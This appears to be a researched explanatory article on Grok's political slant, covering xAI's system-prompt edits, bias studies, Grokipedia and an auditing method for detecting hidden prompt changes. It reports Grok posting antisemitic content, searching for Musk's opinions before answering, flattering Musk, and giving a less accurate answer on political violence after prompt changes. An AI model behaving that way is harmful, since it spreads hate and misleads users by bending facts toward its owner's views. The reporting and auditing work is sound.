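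Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) reprinted a passage in which Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized him the following month, people did celebrate in the streets, and Trump concluded that Grok was "ingenious". The account comes from an unnamed official who was present. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Korea Times, pointed out that even if the account is accurate, no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation.

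Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 and told him to preserve his conversations with Grok and other chatbots as presidential records. Their letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) relies on the press reports for its account of the meeting, so it does not independently confirm them. They argued that a chatbot's designers can manipulate it to suit their own commercial or political agendas, and gave Musk's changes to Grok as an example. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires.

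## What happened when xAI later changed Grok's political answers?

Musk had promised to change Grok's politics long before anyone asked it about Trump and Putin. In December 2023, a month after the first version was released, the researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire that scores people from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Grok scored as left-leaning and libertarian, much like ChatGPT, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023). Musk thought the chart of the results was exaggerated, but said xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

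The early Grok was not unusual in leaning left. Rozado also gave 11 political tests to 24 language models, and most came out left of centre (Rozado, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*). When he later tested newer models, Grok 3 was closer to the centre than the others on average across four tests (Rozado, *New results of state of the art LLMs*). By this measure, Grok 3 was one of the less left-leaning chatbots available, so a left-wing slant peculiar to Grok is a poor explanation for its rating of Trump as a likely Russian asset.

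### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of xAI's changes to the system prompt. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly. They ran the questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, which recreated Grok's earlier behaviour, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

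By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy. About a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the analysis that FlowingData quotes. Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left.

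The reporters asked each question repeatedly, which reduces the effect of chance. If the model behind the API stayed the same, any remaining difference between two runs must come from the prompt. The test is therefore good at isolating the prompt's effect, but it cannot measure the effect of retraining, which xAI was also working on. In June Musk vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke does not exist.

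xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices, and the comparison supports this as far as the gap between the two versions goes. "Neutral" is relative here, however. The Times itself noted that most studies find ChatGPT and Gemini left-leaning, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

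The leftward movement on social issues is harder to explain. The prompts told Grok to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but didn't tell it to be conservative, and the model may have applied these instructions differently from topic to topic. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it still criticised Musk every day. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk blamed the internet, which he said contains far more bad writing from the left than from the right.

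### One question before and after Musk's complaint

The Times also tracked Grok's answer to the factual question of whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics".

In mid-June a user asked Grok the same question on X. Grok replied that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", and mentioned the Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, according to The Independent. Musk called this "objectively false" and wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media". When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it said it did not fully agree and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, according to Gizmodo's *Elon says he's working to fix Grok*.

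By 6 July xAI had changed the prompt, and the Times got the opposite answer about political violence, that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Nothing that happened in the three weeks between the June and July answers could have reversed a nine-year record. Multiple studies support the claim that right-wing violence has been deadlier, so the update made the answer more conservative and less accurate. The May and July answers are better to compare, because the June answer came from the live service, where Grok can also draw on other users' posts.

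The July prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Two months earlier, the prompt had only told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. After the July change, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

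Another answer moved even closer to Musk's own opinions. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The 41 questions are a better guide to how Grok changed overall than striking examples like this one.

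### Side effects

On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X. It wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" repeatedly appeared in extreme left-wing activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised and blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update had accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the instructions told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The update also led Grok to draw on X posts even when they contained extremist views, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic,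 extremist content*.

The timing fits this account. According to Czopek's chronology, Grok began to describe its earlier posts as an error at about 6 p.m. New York time, 16 hours after the update. But xAI had added the "politically incorrect" line to the regular prompt only a day or two before the update. Both sets of instructions encouraged Grok to offend people, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old code alone would have caused the same posts.

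xAI temporarily withdrew the new line. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative* reports that, in the Times test, the first update after the posts moved Grok's answers considerably to the left, and that this reversed within days. The Decoder says that xAI restored the permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, describing an update from the same day, says that xAI seems to have removed it. They may be referring to prompts for different products.

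Grok 4, which Musk launched on 9 July, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Users could see this in the written steps it works through. When the programmer Simon Willison asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. Agence France-Presse reproduced the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars (AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

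Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended Grok to look for Musk's views. xAI's explanation was that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for those of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. If that is right, a chatbot can pick up its owner's views without being told to, just from having information about who made it. xAI again changed the prompt. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that the new prompt required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

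Grok's answers were still biased towards Musk after the new rule. In November 2025 users shared replies that rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting". In July he had similarly blamed its compliance with users. In January 2025 an earlier Grok had answered that he was not a good person.

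### Could outsiders detect a hidden change?

xAI publishes prompts, but a company could also change one secretly. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to notice this using only a chatbot's answers. An auditor asks a few open-ended questions many times, then asks them again later. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor measures how similar the average of the first batch is to the average of the second.

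To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the auditor pools the two batches, repeatedly splits them at random and measures the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real batches, the auditor reports a change.

The researchers tested the method on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method correctly classified all 50 comparisons, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. They could not use the prompt behind the "white genocide" posts of May 2025 because xAI never released it.

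The test shows that answers have changed but not in which direction, and even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it. The researchers also didn't try it on retrained models. It would be most useful for deciding when to examine a chatbot's answers more closely, and it works only if someone collected answers before the change.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its articles are public and far longer than a chat reply, so researchers can compare thousands of them with Wikipedia's articles on the same people.

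*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models, including Grok 4, rated each article on a scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grok also rated Grokipedia as more biased, but only narrowly, with 65.6% of its articles rated neutral compared with 70.0% of Wikipedia's.

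The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality, while Wikipedia tended to favour politicians from parties that support LGBT equality. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and about 6% in Wikipedia's.

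The judges used a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 article pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. A more serious weakness is that no human raters checked the results, and the judges differed greatly in strictness, with Claude calling 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

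Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a different pattern using a different method. They used a program to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether a biography's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 politicians, they compared the result with a score based on votes in Congress, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, but the relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia.

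They describe the difference between the two encyclopedias as a fixed shift to the right of 0.067 plus 0.227 for each point of the politician's score. The two parts cancel out at a score of about −0.3:

0.067 + 0.227 × (−0.3) ≈ 0

Grokipedia tends to make the most liberal Democrats sound further left than Wikipedia does, and nearly everyone else sound further right. In an earlier sample, 89% of Republican biographies and 53% of Democratic ones sounded further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift.

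The program cannot tell whether an author is taking a side or describing a politician's positions in more detail, so part of the stretching may be harmless. A simple instruction to favour Republicans would not explain why the most liberal Democrats move left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

### The Grok versions of 2026

Tests of Grok have produced conflicting results. Vlahos and colleagues cite one evaluation that places it among the left-leaning majority of chatbots and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. An average can also hide strong positions in both directions. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, found that Grok 4 gave left-leaning answers to 67.4% of questions and right-leaning ones to 32.0%. It took a strong position in one direction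 or the other on 67.9%, more than any other model in the test.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues measured whether models treat the two political sides alike. They made 50 pairs of subjects, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and used the same wording to request praise and criticism of each. One score measures whether the two answers are similar in tone and framing, and the other measures whether the model gives real help with such requests. A model that evades every question can do well on the first score but not on the second.

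| Model | Similar tone | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

The two Grok models had the highest and lowest averages of the seven commercial models tested. Grok 4.3 scored 53% on a separate test of whether models help equally with requests from opposing sides. The other commercial models in that test scored between 82% and 91%.

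In a third test, models chose between pairs of policies. Their choices placed them on a scale with American politicians, whose preferences another AI model had simulated. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, on the Republican side, compared with +9.7 for Trump, −8.0 for GPT-5.5 and −9.4 for Joe Biden. Its policy preferences were thus closer to the middle than GPT-5.5's, but it treated the two sides less equally when handling requests.

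This result may also point to a change in training. In 2025 the Times found that Grok without xAI's instructions answered much like ChatGPT or Gemini. Phan and colleagues appear to have tested Grok 4.3 through the API too, without the prompt used on X, and its answers differed sharply from its rivals'. This would be consistent with xAI having moved some of the slant from the prompt into the model's weights, but the evidence is only suggestive because the tests were different.

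To test whether a prompt can make a model fairer, Phan and colleagues also added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. The model became more balanced, mainly by becoming more cautious. Its score for similar tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

Training worked better. The researchers used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model. Half asked it to make the case for or against something on the left or right, and rewarded it for helping. The other half asked about a political topic in general. For these, a judge model compared the answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, and gave up to 4 points for being halfway between them. The training program multiplied this by a score of up to 3 for being useful:

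- Balanced and useful: 4 × 3 = 12
- Balanced but evasive: 4 × 1 = 4
- Useful but completely one-sided: 1 × 3 = 3

The model's score for similar tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than any commercial model's. But "balanced" here means halfway between two AI-written examples. On a factual question, such as which side has been more violent, the halfway point may be wrong.

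### Pressure from government

Meanwhile, American officials were putting pressure on chatbot developers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, but not xAI, to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded information about how the companies designed their chatbots and suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. On 23 July Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not apply to chatbots offered to the public, and it lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.
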